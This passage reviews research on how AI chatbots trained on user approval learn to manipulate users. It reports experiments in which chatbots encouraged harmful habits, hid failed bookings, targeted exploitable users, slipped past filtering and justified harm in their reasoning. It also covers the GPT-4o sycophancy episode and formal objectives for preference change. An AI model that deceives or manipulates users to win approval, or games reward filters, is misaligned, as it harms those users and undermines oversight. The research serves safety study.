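4. A training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization made replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the disapproved ones less likely.

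They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. The conversations began from 128,000 different prompts, covering four kinds of use and 28 narrower situations ("sub-environments"), such as gambling or booking a hotel.

| Use | Situations | Opening prompts | What the chatbot learned to do | How this won approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | 12 | 76,800 | Encourage harmful habits that users wanted to indulge | Exploiting an existing preference |
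| Help with bookings | 4 | 12,800 | Conceal that a booking had failed, or steer users away from booking | Deception, and sometimes an attempt to change what the user wanted |
| Advice on a risky choice | 8 | 25,600 | Push undecided users towards the harmful option | Influencing a choice, partly by leaving out its drawbacks |
| Political questions | 4 | 12,800 | Agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view | Exploiting an existing preference |

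Before training, the chatbot's behaviour was almost entirely acceptable, apart from some of its advice on risky choices. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. In the political conversations, the chatbot already tended to agree with users, and training made it agree with even the most extreme views. The researchers found similar behaviour when they started from other safety-trained models. An alternative training method also gave similar results, but more slowly.

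The training method relied on random differences in how much replies pleased users, and these were enough to overcome the model's safety training. But the reward always came within one or two exchanges. When Williams and colleagues extended conversations to as many as ten steps, training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm. Their experiments therefore don't show that a chatbot can learn to change someone slowly over months.

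These experiments also don't show lasting changes in preferences. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" rather than "tampering", because "tampering" would suggest a deeper and more lasting influence, such as a change in values. Their simulated users were language models playing a role for a few messages, so they had no lasting preferences to change. The risky-choice conversations come closest to showing a change in preferences, because training made undecided users more likely to choose the harmful option. But those users might only have come to believe that the option was safer, without changing what they cared about.

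### Singling out the users who can be exploited

Many real users of a therapy-style chatbot would object if it encouraged a habit they were trying to break. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated users into exploitable users, who rewarded such encouragement, and others who did not. The chatbot received a short profile of each user, as it might from a memory feature. The exploitable users' profiles implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot.

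Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and behaved appropriately with almost everyone else. How harmfully it treated exploitable users depended little on their share of the population. In a blog post with the same title as their paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers suggest that the number of examples matters more than the proportion. They point out that a language model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris.

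The profiles made exploitable users easy to recognise, so the researchers also tried weaker clues. In these tests, half the users were exploitable. When the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than when they mentioned gullibility. When there were no profiles and the opening messages were hard to tell apart, it struggled to identify exploitable users with one exchange but not with two. When the openings were identical, it had to rely on the user's later messages and made many mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% with others.

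The share of exploitable users matters more when the clues that identify them are weak. For example, suppose that encouraging a bad habit raises an exploitable user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 5. The chatbot gains on average only if the user has more than a 5/8 chance of being exploitable. If half of all users are exploitable, a clue that is twice as common among them as among other users is enough. If only 2% are, the clue has to be about 82 times as common. The result for 2% of users therefore depends on how clearly the profiles identified them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) say in the published version of the paper that the incentive to tailor these strategies depends partly on how easy such users are to identify.

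### Two safeguards that did not solve the problem

Williams and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of training on approval without the harm. They first mixed standard safety-training examples into every round. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data, but it did improve the chatbot's scores on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

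The "answers" test below measures how much a user's suggestion changes the accuracy of a model's answers to quiz questions. The "feedback" test measures how much a model's assessment of a piece of work changes when the user gives an opinion of it. The toxicity score is the proportion of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. Lower scores are better on all three.

| Therapy-style chatbot | Sycophancy (answers) | Sycophancy (feedback) | Toxicity |
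|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on approval | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| All users exploitable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 2% of users exploitable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| With safety examples added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

On these tests, the chatbot that had learned to exploit 2% of users looked no worse than the original. The one trained with extra safety examples looked better than the original, though it still encouraged harmful habits. When a reader of the blog post asked whether including exploitable users' profiles would improve the tests, one of the researchers replied that such tests would probably catch some of the harmful behaviour, but not all.

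The other safeguard used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot learned from them. The researchers tried several versions of this filter, which often reduced the harm, but none was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, filtering could stop the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it led the chatbot to learn to persuade users that they did not want to book. This persuasion is probably harder to detect than the false claims, because a customer will eventually notice a missing booking but may not question why she lost interest in the trip.

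Filtering failed for different reasons in different kinds of conversation. In the booking and risky-choice conversations, the filter often missed subtle steering, even though its instructions for bookings stated that hiding errors from the user was deceptive. In the therapy-style and political conversations, it caught most of the harmful examples, but the chatbot still became harmful. Eventually the filter rejected almost every therapy-style conversation.

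The researchers think the chatbot learned from the mild examples that remained. If users consistently prefer a slightly more indulgent reply, the chatbot may learn to be more indulgent than any example in its training data. If this is right, developers can't make the data safe just by checking each conversation separately. They would also have to look for patterns in which replies users prefer.

Reading the chatbot's reasoning might not reveal the problem either. When Williams and colleagues asked the trained chatbot to write out its reasons before replying, it occasionally described exploiting the user's weaknesses, but more often justified the harmful advice as being in the user's interest. The training had not included written reasoning, so it had not directly rewarded these justifications.

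### How much depends on the simulation

A sceptic could say that training produced bad behaviour because the researchers invented users who reward it. Some of the set-up is clearly artificial. The booking tool always failed, and users who took the harmful option in the risky-choice conversations had a good experience, which raised their later ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic.

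They reply that they wanted to show that this behaviour can emerge in plausible situations, not how often it does. A small minority of real users who give exploitable feedback may be enough to produce it, since a system can learn during training to target them. Such users probably exist, because people like to have their views confirmed and often rate advice before its consequences appear. They may also be unable to see what a chatbot has done, and a few may deliberately reward harmful replies.

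This reply works best for the booking conversations, because any user may thank a chatbot for a failed booking if the failure is hidden from her. It is less convincing for therapy-style conversations, where it holds only if exploitable users are recognisable and numerous enough for the chatbot to learn from them. The researchers built both conditions into the simulation. They used a simulation because repeatedly retraining a chatbot on real people's feedback would have been very expensive and might have raised ethical problems.

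In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people limited time to judge answers to reading-comprehension and programming questions. After RLHF, models became better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks. The judges' rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programming ones. This is evidence that the models misled people about whether answers were correct, but not that they changed people's preferences.

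Williams and colleagues also noticed that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. This fits their results, but there are very few cases and no comparison with similar platforms that train differently.

### Approval from real users

A better-documented case is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI wrote that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had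 been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's usual tests looked good before the release, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later said it would add such tests and treat behavioural problems like this as grounds for blocking a release.

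The update is a real example of a system exploiting people's existing liking for agreement. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account doesn't establish how much of the effect came from users' ratings. The account also doesn't show whether the update changed anyone's preferences in the few days it was available. More generally, Williams and colleagues note that it is still unclear how much sycophancy comes from this kind of training and how much from the text models learn from first.

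Sycophantic replies can change users' judgments and intentions as well as earn higher ratings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants in total, sycophantic AI made people more convinced they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use the system again.

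The participants changed their minds about who was right and became less willing to make peace. But the experiments did not establish that they cared less about the other person. The change in belief might explain their reluctance, since someone who thinks she has done nothing wrong has less reason to apologise. The study is more direct evidence about training on approval, because a developer who used these participants' ratings would have rewarded the replies that made them less willing to make peace.

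Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, they analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for ones that might distort a person's beliefs about reality, lead her to make value judgements that were not really her own, or lead her to act against her values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and the rate for value judgements was about one in 2,100. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and other personal matters.

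Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. Ratings fell below the usual level when there were signs that users had acted on distorted value judgements or against their own values, but users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still rated the conversations favourably. Later ratings may therefore correct some mistakes, but they are least likely to correct the ones that users haven't discovered. The study had no independent record of what users wanted before or after the conversations, so it could identify a risk that their values had changed but could not measure the change.

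Developers' safety policies mostly address a different risk, the deliberate misuse of models to manipulate people. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company monitors. The new category covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Testing what a model can do when instructed to manipulate people won't necessarily reveal what it has learned to do to get users' approval.

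There is also a good case for training on individual approval. Gârbacea (2026) argues that systems trained on averaged judgements serve many people badly, in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications, a model trained on the average will be too blunt for the minority. She wants systems to learn continuously from each user's ratings and behaviour. She accepts that this could allow manipulation, but thinks the risk is manageable if the same safety limits apply to everyone.

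Those limits would have to catch the subtle steering that the filters missed in Williams and colleagues' experiments. When developers rely on paid raters, a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses common among raters. Personalisation would remove that protection, because a model that learns from one person's ratings for years can learn that person's weaknesses as well.

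## Past, present or future: which of a person's preferences should count

Over the years that an assistant learns from Alice, her preferences about what it should do will change. Developers could give it a fixed objective by using her preferences at one moment to score the whole period. Carroll and colleagues work out what happens if that moment is the beginning or the end of the period.

### Judging everything by the preferences at the start

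If developers fix the target at the start, the system maximises

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₀(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R_θ₀(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … (H terms in all)

The subscript θ₀ is the person's cognitive state when the system starts. It is the same in every term, whereas in the real-time objective the subscript changes as her cognitive state does. This *initial-preference* objective is attractive because the system can't alter θ₀, so it gains nothing by making her easier to please. If Bob starts in his natural state, then for any horizon the best policy is never to show him conspiracy theories.

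Developers may come close to this objective when they learn a reward model from someone's judgements and then use it to train a system over long conversations. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained this way for a man who currently endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would probably encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them later.

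A fixed target also makes a person's later disappointment irrelevant. For example, a reader might give clickbait 3 points and news 2 while she trusts a service, but give clickbait 0 and news 1 once clickbait has disillusioned her. By her initial scores, ten items of clickbait are worth 30 points and ten items of news 20, so the system serves only clickbait, even though she stops liking it after the first item.

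Lock-in means holding in place preferences that a person or society would otherwise have changed. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system, the initial-preference objective keeps him one. Even if he returns to his natural state by chance and objects to the theories, the best policy under this objective is to show him more of them until he believes them again. Retraining the system regularly wouldn't necessarily help, because Bob, as a conspiracy theorist, would tell the developers that he wants more conspiracy theories.

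Lock-in can also prevent a change that would otherwise happen by accident. Suppose the human in the onion-soup game starts out caring only about plates. She wanders over to the onions and notices that she could easily drop one in a pot on her way back, which would help the team's score. But doing so would also make her like onions more, and she might then deliver fewer plates. Under the initial-preference objective, the robot gains by blocking her before she can add the onion.

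People sometimes want to be locked in to a preference, as Alice did when she told her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. But the initial-preference objective locks in every preference she had at the start, including those she would have been glad to lose.

### Derek the poet

Fixing the target at the start can also lead a system to change the person. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Their character Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike it.

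The best policy by Derek's initial preferences is to push him into poetry and keep him there. But this changes his preferences so that he rates his life as a poet −10 at every step. If a step is a week, a year of poetry totals −520 by his new preferences, and the total keeps falling for as long as the assistant continues. Replacing −10 with a lower number could make the outcome arbitrarily bad.

The assistant gains nothing from changing Derek's preferences. It changes them because he can't live as a poet without coming to dislike that life. So a system can have an influence incentive even if its objective doesn't account for any change in the person's preferences.

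It is less clear whether the assistant has served Derek badly. He wanted to be a poet whether or not it made him happy, and many people admire those who suffer for their art. Carroll and colleagues label the result undesirable, but say such labels are their own judgements and that readers may object. The case against the assistant is stronger if Derek, now a poet, asks it to stop, because the objective gives his request no weight.

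Developers could instead have the assistant follow Derek's present preferences. In a version that Tom Everitt and others have studied, the system plans at each step as if the person's current preferences will never change, and makes a new plan when they do. The assistant then urges Derek towards poetry while he is ambitious and stops once he dislikes it. But in this example his ambition returns when the assistant stops, so the assistant starts urging him again, and he could spend years taking up poetry and giving it up. The same version would keep Bob in whichever state it found him.

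### Judging everything by the preferences at the end

People often understand an experience better afterwards. A child who hates practising the piano may be grateful as an adult that her parents insisted. This is the case for a *final-preference* objective, which scores every step by the person's cognitive state at the end, θ_H:

R_θ_H(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ_H(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R_θ_H(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … (H terms in all)

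The problem is that the system can influence θ_H. Suppose it has a horizon of one step and Bob starts in his natural state. If it does nothing, he stays that way and awards 10 points. If it shows him a conspiracy theory, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and awards 100 points for having been shown it. Under the real-time objective, the same action would have scored −100, because Bob would have judged it in his natural state. Shortening the horizon doesn't prevent this, because the person judges the action after it has changed their preferences.

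Carroll and colleagues call this objective a "carte blanche" for influence, because it ignores any objections the person had before their preferences changed. They see a resemblance to standard RLHF, in which raters compare responses after reading them. A response can get a better rating by flattering the rater, sounding confident or leaving something out.

The result is stranger for Derek, because the best policy is to keep him working as a poet until the last step and then stop. His old ambition returns in time for the final evaluation, so he approves of all the poetry he had to write while unhappy. Even if he is unhappy for 99 of the 100 steps, those steps count as successes.

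The final-preference objective does protect the reader from clickbait. After ten news items, she trusts the service and gives them 20 points in total. If she has seen any clickbait, she ends up disillusioned and gives each news item 1 point and the clickbait nothing, so the total is below 10. Using her final preferences works well here because the harmful influence makes her a harsher judge, whereas in Bob's case it makes him more generous.

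### Whether past desires still count

Parfit's discussion helps explain why fixing the target at the start seems right in some cases and wrong in others. He pointed out that many desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises usually wants this only if she will still feel like swimming then, so nobody fails her by letting her stay on the beach if she changes her mind.

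The initial-preference objective can't represent this condition, because R_θ₀ scores what happens and what the system does, and the score can't depend on what the person wants by then. The objective therefore treats the wish to swim like Alice's instruction to refuse her later requests, which she meant to apply even if she changed her mind.

Other desires are unconditional. Parfit considered someone who, when young, most wanted to be a poet, whether or not he would still want it later. He is now older and no longer wants this. If past desires count, his strong earlier desire gives him a reason to write poems now. Parfit expected most people to find this hard to believe.

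But if a desire stops counting as soon as the person loses it, an assistant can escape an instruction by removing the desire behind it. Alice's assistant owed her some help with her diet, and it seems wrong that it could end that obligation by talking her out of caring. How she lost the desire appears to matter too. Parfit's older man changed his mind without anyone trying to change it, so his case doesn't settle whether Alice's lost desire should still count.

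### Whether satisfying a created desire does any good

Parfit also considered the creation of new desires. In his example, someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and he will always supply one. The dose is neither pleasant nor painful, and neither is the desire if you satisfy it promptly. A theory that adds up satisfied desires implies that your life will go better, because you will satisfy a strong desire every day. Parfit thought hardly anyone would accept the offer.

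The example is a problem for any theory that measures well-being by a running total. In *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, Hemmerich (2023) argues that desire-satisfaction theories need a principle for combining satisfactions, sets out four they could adopt, and warns that trivially satisfied desires are a problem for these theories. An assistant that could give someone such desires could easily raise her total.

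Parfit's reply was to count only *global* preferences, which are about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. Most people would prefer a life without the drug to a life of daily injections, even if every craving were satisfied. On this view, satisfying the cravings adds nothing unless the person prefers a life that contains them.

This works well in the drug case because the addict would probably agree. He wants his next dose, but he can still see that the arrangement is pointless. Bob's case is harder because his preferences about the whole period conflict between his two states. Global preferences can change like any others, so the theory still needs to specify when the person must hold them.

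The German philosopher Christoph Fehige took a different approach in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998). Suppose we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give a woman, Kate, a pill that makes her wish this tree were red. Fehige thought we would have done her no good. He held that "we have obligations to make preferrers satisfied, but no obligations to make satisfied preferrers." On this view, which he called antifrustrationism, a satisfied preference is no better than no preference at all, and only frustrated preferences affect how good things are.

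Antifrustrationism would remove the main reward for changing Bob. His delight in each new conspiracy theory would add no value, and the natural Bob's objection to the first theory would count as a loss. If the natural Bob is otherwise fully satisfied, a system that minimises frustration does better by leaving him alone, over any time horizon.

But most people are not fully satisfied, and replacing a want that is hard to satisfy with an easier one reduces frustration. Alice wants to eat well and often fails. An assistant could end this frustration by making her stop caring about her diet. Fehige could reply that the erased want still counts as frustrated, but then he would be giving weight to past wants and need to explain which ones count. His view discourages a system from adding wants, but by itself doesn't discourage removing them.

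The best-known objection is that this view seems to make even a very happy life worse than no life. If a satisfied preference is only as good as having no preference, and a frustrated one is worse, then a preference that might be frustrated is never worth creating for its own sake, and every real life contains some frustration. *Against Conditional Beneficence* makes a related objection to the philosopher Johann Frick, arguing that purely negative views of this kind give us reasons to prevent bad lives, but no reason to want good ones except as a means to something else. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists several published critics of Fehige in a research proposal that suggests a defence of antifrustrationism, and singles out Arrhenius, Ryberg, Danielsson and Holtug as the most interesting.

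### Weighing a person's selves against each other

We could give some weight to a person's preferences at every moment instead of choosing one moment. Richard Pettigrew defends this approach in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), which is about people whose decisions will change what they value. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, he holds that a rational choice should follow a weighted combination of the values of the person's past, present and expected future selves. Pettigrew calls this the Aggregate Utility Solution.

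To see how much depends on the weights, let each of Bob's selves over ten steps score the whole period, and count only the selves who would exist under each plan. If the system never shows him conspiracy theories, all ten selves are natural and each gives the period 100 points, so any weighted average is 100. If it always shows them, the first self gives the period −1,000 and the other nine give it 1,000. With equal weights the average is

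0.1 × (−1,000) + 0.9 × 1,000 = 800

These totals are the same as under the real-time objective, so the system again scores higher by changing him. It would leave him unchanged only if the first self had more than 45% of the weight.

The calculation also has the same problem of scale as the real-time objective. If we divide the conspiracy theorist's scores by ten, the average for showing the theories falls from 800 to −10, and the system doesn't show them to Bob even with equal weights.

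These difficulties are worse for an AI system than for a person making her own decision. Pettigrew wrote about someone who lives with the result of her own choice and can decide how much her later selves matter to her. An assistant that chooses for someone also affects which later selves that person will have. If its objective gives weight to each later self's preferences, it can score higher by bringing about more selves who approve of it.

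### Acting only when every self agrees

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that avoids weights. They call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if every cognitive state the person could reach rates it at least as highly as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ

EU_θ(π) is the total reward that the person in state θ would expect from policy π over the whole period. If several policies pass, the system must choose one that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other passing policy would be better for one self without being worse for any other. Carroll and colleagues call the combined rule ParetoUD.

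The rule needs no common scale, because it never compares one self's scores with another's. Dividing all the conspiracy theorist's scores by ten, for example, doesn't change how he ranks the policies. The rule also allows influence that every self welcomes, which matters for tutors and therapy chatbots. The other seven objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare can each produce a policy that some version of the person considers worse than having no system.

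The drawback of this rule is that every reachable self can veto a plan, so the more a person's possible selves disagree, the less the rule permits. Over three steps, the natural Bob gives inaction 30 points. Each conspiracy theory the system shows him lowers this by 110, so he vetoes any plan that includes one, and inaction is the system's only option. That seems right for Bob. But the numbers are the same for Diana on her couch, so her personal trainer is never allowed to nudge her to exercise, however grateful she would be once she started.

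The rule also gives a veto to possible selves whom few people would trust with one. Suppose a man will drift into compulsive gambling if nobody intervenes, and will then want to continue. An assistant could easily steer him away. But the gambler is one of his possible selves and would rate the intervention below inaction, so the rule forbids it. To avoid influencing him, the assistant must let him become someone he does not now want to be.

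Requiring unanimity can also permit questionable actions. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, and he scores his day at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant could make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD permits this because all his possible selves would rate it at least as highly as inaction. But Charlie would then score his day at −5, because he would still miss his target and would also worry about it. Each self judges the amount of water with its own level of worry held fixed, so the comparison leaves out the worry that the assistant adds.

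Carroll and colleagues accept that in many settings inaction may be the only policy that passes. They suggest this could be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system. This is reasonable advice for a new product, but it assumes that leaving people alone is a fair standard, and the gambler's case shows it may not be.

### Eight objectives and five examples

The table shows the best policy for each of five invented people under the objectives described so far. Bob starts in his natural state and Diana starts out tired.

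| Objective | Bob | Derek | News reader | Diana | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Show conspiracy theories | Leave him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step | Nudge her | Leave him alone |
| Initial-preference | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait | Leave her alone | Make him aim for three units |
| Final-preference | Show conspiracy theories | Push him into poetry, then stop at the last step | News | Nudge her | Leave him alone |
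| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News | Leave her alone | Make him aim for three units |

Carroll and colleagues compare four other objectives on the same examples. One has a horizon of a single step, two are based on how the person would have developed without the system, and one uses a single set of preferences that the developers consider correct. They conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful, and that there may be no straightforward solution.

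Carroll and colleagues describe their five small examples as "proofs of existence" of failures, which is enough to refute a general claim. Anyone who says that fixing the target at the start removes the incentive to change people, for instance, has to account for Derek's case. The examples don't show how often such cases occur, or which objective would do least harm in a real product. An objective that fails in one of the five might still work well for most users. The comparison also doesn't rule out a better objective that nobody has thought of.

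Bob's case and Diana's have the same mathematical structure, and this counts even against objectives that nobody has proposed yet. If a system should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, any objective that uses only that structure must be wrong about one of them. But this argument depends on accepting both verdicts, and on the model leaving out whatever makes the cases different. A developer could add that information, for example by recording that Diana wants to be fitter, though someone would have to decide which such facts matter.

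The examples also assume that the system has perfect information about how every possible self would score every outcome. In practice, developers would have to learn these scores from many people in different states of mind, and would make mistakes. Carroll and colleagues argue that this simplification strengthens their conclusion, since better data would not tell developers which self's scores to use. They remain cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help friends who are changing without first agreeing on a theory of how to do it.

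### When a whole society uses such assistants

If millions of people use assistants that hold them to their earlier preferences, social norms may change more slowly too. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by three researchers at Google DeepMind, explores this with a mathematical model in which everyone has a personal assistant. The model represents each person's values as a list of numbers, V, and the assistant's estimate of those values as a second list, M. A third list, E, contains the values that would serve the person best in current conditions, so it changes when conditions do, for instance as a population ages.

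In the full model, people's values also shift at random and move towards those of their neighbours. Without these two effects, the equations are

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

Here w is how quickly the person adapts to new conditions, λ is how quickly the assistant updates its estimate, and α is how strongly the assistant pulls her towards that estimate. The researchers call α "alignment strength", though they acknowledge this usage may not be standard. When her values are changing, M lags behind V, so the assistant pulls her towards her past values.

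Suppose E moves at a steady speed v. In the long run, the person's values move at the same speed but remain behind by a distance of

v(α + λ) / (λw)

In the paper's default simulation settings, the assistant's pull (α) and its speed (λ) are both 0.1, and w is 0.05. She is then 40 steps behind current conditions, compared with 20 without the assistant's pull. If the pull rises to 0.5, she is 120 steps behind. A quicker assistant does much less harm, because with α at 0.1 and λ at 0.5 she is only 24 steps behind.

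She may not notice any of this. The distance between her values and the assistant's estimate is v/λ, or ten steps of change at the default settings, regardless of the strength of the pull, α. People in the model base how much they use an assistant on how closely it matches their values, so a stronger pull leaves them further behind without making them use it less. The researchers call this a "trust trap". Sycophancy can worsen the trap by making the match seem closer than it is.

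The paper proves that, under steady change, the total error always rises with α, so the best fixed value of α is as close to zero as possible. This follows almost directly from the model's setup, in which α pulls people towards their past and brings them no benefit. The theorem is therefore not evidence that assistants which understand people better leave them worse off.

The researchers also simulated 1,000 people and their assistants, with sudden changes in the values that would serve people best. Recovery took longer when the pull was stronger, and became much slower when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. After one extreme shock, people with an α of 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with an α of 0.5 stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants heavily. The paper calls this lock-in. But in the simplified equations, the assistant's estimate eventually catches up if conditions stop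 changing, and its pull disappears. The person then adapts fully, however strong the pull was. The equations therefore support a claim about long delays, which can do a great deal of harm, but not about permanent lock-in.

The delay can spread if institutions respond to what people value. In an extension of the model, E also moves towards the population's average values at a rate κ. The speed of change in society is then

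v / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

where v is now the speed at which outside forces alone would move it. If κ is 0.05 and the other settings are at their defaults, society changes at one-third of that speed. Without the assistants' pull it would change at half that speed, and with α at 0.5 at one-seventh. The researchers call this "double stagnation", because people hold back their institutions as well as themselves.

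Values can also become more uniform. If neighbours influence each other strongly enough, groups in very different circumstances converge on the same average values, which may suit none of them. In the model this happens even without AI, but developers can cause a similar effect by building the same set of values into every assistant. The paper also cites 2026 work by Tsirtsis and others, who extended a standard model of opinion change and found that AI systems that mediate people's communication can amplify biases across a network.

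As a remedy, the researchers propose reducing the assistant's pull whenever a person's values are far from those that suit current conditions, and restoring it once she has adapted. In their simulation, this worked better if the assistant also learned faster during the change. Otherwise, restoring the pull drew her back toward the assistant's outdated estimate. The model assumes that E is known, but a real assistant would have to measure how far her values are from the right ones, and the researchers say developers would have to rely on indirect signals for this.

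The model has other limits. It uses no data from real people, gives everyone an assistant with the same settings, and keeps the same people throughout, so no new generation grows up with different values. It also assumes that moving toward E is always right. The researchers acknowledge that this is false when, for example, a society is abandoning its protection of human rights. An assistant that held people to their earlier values might then benefit them, but in the model this would count as a failure to adapt.

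## Objectives designed to remove the incentive to influence

Each objective discussed so far requires developers to decide which of a person's preferences should count, and in Bob's case that decision determines what happens to him. Some researchers try to avoid this decision by designing an objective under which the system gains nothing from changing what a person wants.

### Cutting a path from action to reward

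Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, divide the system's surroundings into a part for which developers can safely write rewards and a part that is *delicate*. Something is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. A viewer's political beliefs are a likely example. A developer can score the bandwidth a video uses, but would struggle to score every political view, and many people would object to a company trying. A share price can also be delicate, because the law may forbid a trading system from deliberately moving it.

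Leaving the delicate part out of the reward function is not enough, because it can still affect things that the reward function includes. Suppose a news feed earns a point for each click. The article it shows today can affect its total in several ways:

- The reader may click on the article.
- She may enjoy it and visit more often, giving the feed more chances of a click.
- The article may change her interests, which affect what she clicks on later.
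- Visiting more often may also change her interests, with the same result.

If a user's interests are delicate, Farquhar and colleagues cut the causal links into them from the article and from how often she visits. They keep the links that lead out of her interests, because a feed that ignored what she liked would be useless to her. The result is a *path-specific objective*, which counts only the reward that reaches the system by the remaining paths.

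Cutting a link changes how developers calculate the reward in training, but it doesn't change the reader. They choose a default action, estimate how her interests would have developed after it, and use those interests to score whatever the system does. If a is an action, ā the default and Z the delicate state, then

score of a = total reward if the system does a while Z develops as it would have after ā

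The music service described earlier could earn more by turning a lover of rare live recordings into a pop fan. Over 200 days, live recordings earn 1,000 points and pop earns 1,050, so an ordinary system changes her taste. If she would have kept loving live recordings by default, the path-specific objective scores each day of pop at the 1 point she would give it with her original taste. Pop then totals only 200 points, so the service plays live recordings, and the developers don't have to decide which taste is better.

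Developers still have to estimate how the delicate state would change by default. Farquhar and colleagues consider it most principled to pick a trusted policy and simulate how the state would change under it. If developers can't simulate this, they can use a simple rule for how the state usually changes, or assume that it stays as it is. Several methods described earlier are versions of this approach. For example, the counterfactual agent that based its career on what the mother would have said used a default policy, and a system that plans as if a person's current preferences will never change holds the delicate state fixed.

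Experiments can't generally supply the missing information. Scoring a month of pop correctly requires knowing how a listener would react on day 30 if she had heard all that pop but kept the taste of someone who hadn't, and no such listener exists. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments can identify these effects over only one time step, and that identifying them over longer periods requires a simulator or further assumptions. However, even an inaccurate estimate of the default removes the incentive, as long as it doesn't depend on what the system does.

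### No incentive, but still some influence

In the paper's smallest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round is worth 1 point and the short way is worth 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The researchers then treat the person's position as delicate and calculate the reward as if the person were still on the path. Pushing the person no longer increases the reward, so the agent goes the long way.

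Developers could prevent this particular behaviour by deducting points for pushing people into rivers. Farquhar and colleagues use a simple case to show how the mechanism works, but they intend the mechanism for cases where nobody can write down the right penalty.

They also gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so that it sometimes pushed the person in by accident. It then took the short way, since the path was clear. They count this as an advantage, because the agent responds to changes in the world without deliberately causing them. But such an agent also has no reason to be careful. Walking in a way that made accidents less likely would not change its score, because the calculation leaves out its effect on where the person ends up. A feed with the same kind of objective would have no reason either to change a reader's politics or to avoid changing them.

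The researchers tested the method on a larger problem, reusing Krueger and colleagues' simulated news feed. They treated users' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty to the service, reasoning that a feed may fairly win loyalty by being good. All three ways of estimating the default slowed the drift in interests, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. The method left changes in loyalty about the same, as intended.

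Some drift remained because the simulation made any exposure to a topic increase interest in it. Even a feed that chose articles at random changed people's interests. An accurate feed changed them faster, even without an incentive to do so, because it showed each person the same topics more often.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate state to be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens under exactly the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be stable in this way, because most people can think critically and many influences pull them in different directions. Hayek's argument about advertising is similar, and both arguments are weaker when one system supplies much of what a person reads.

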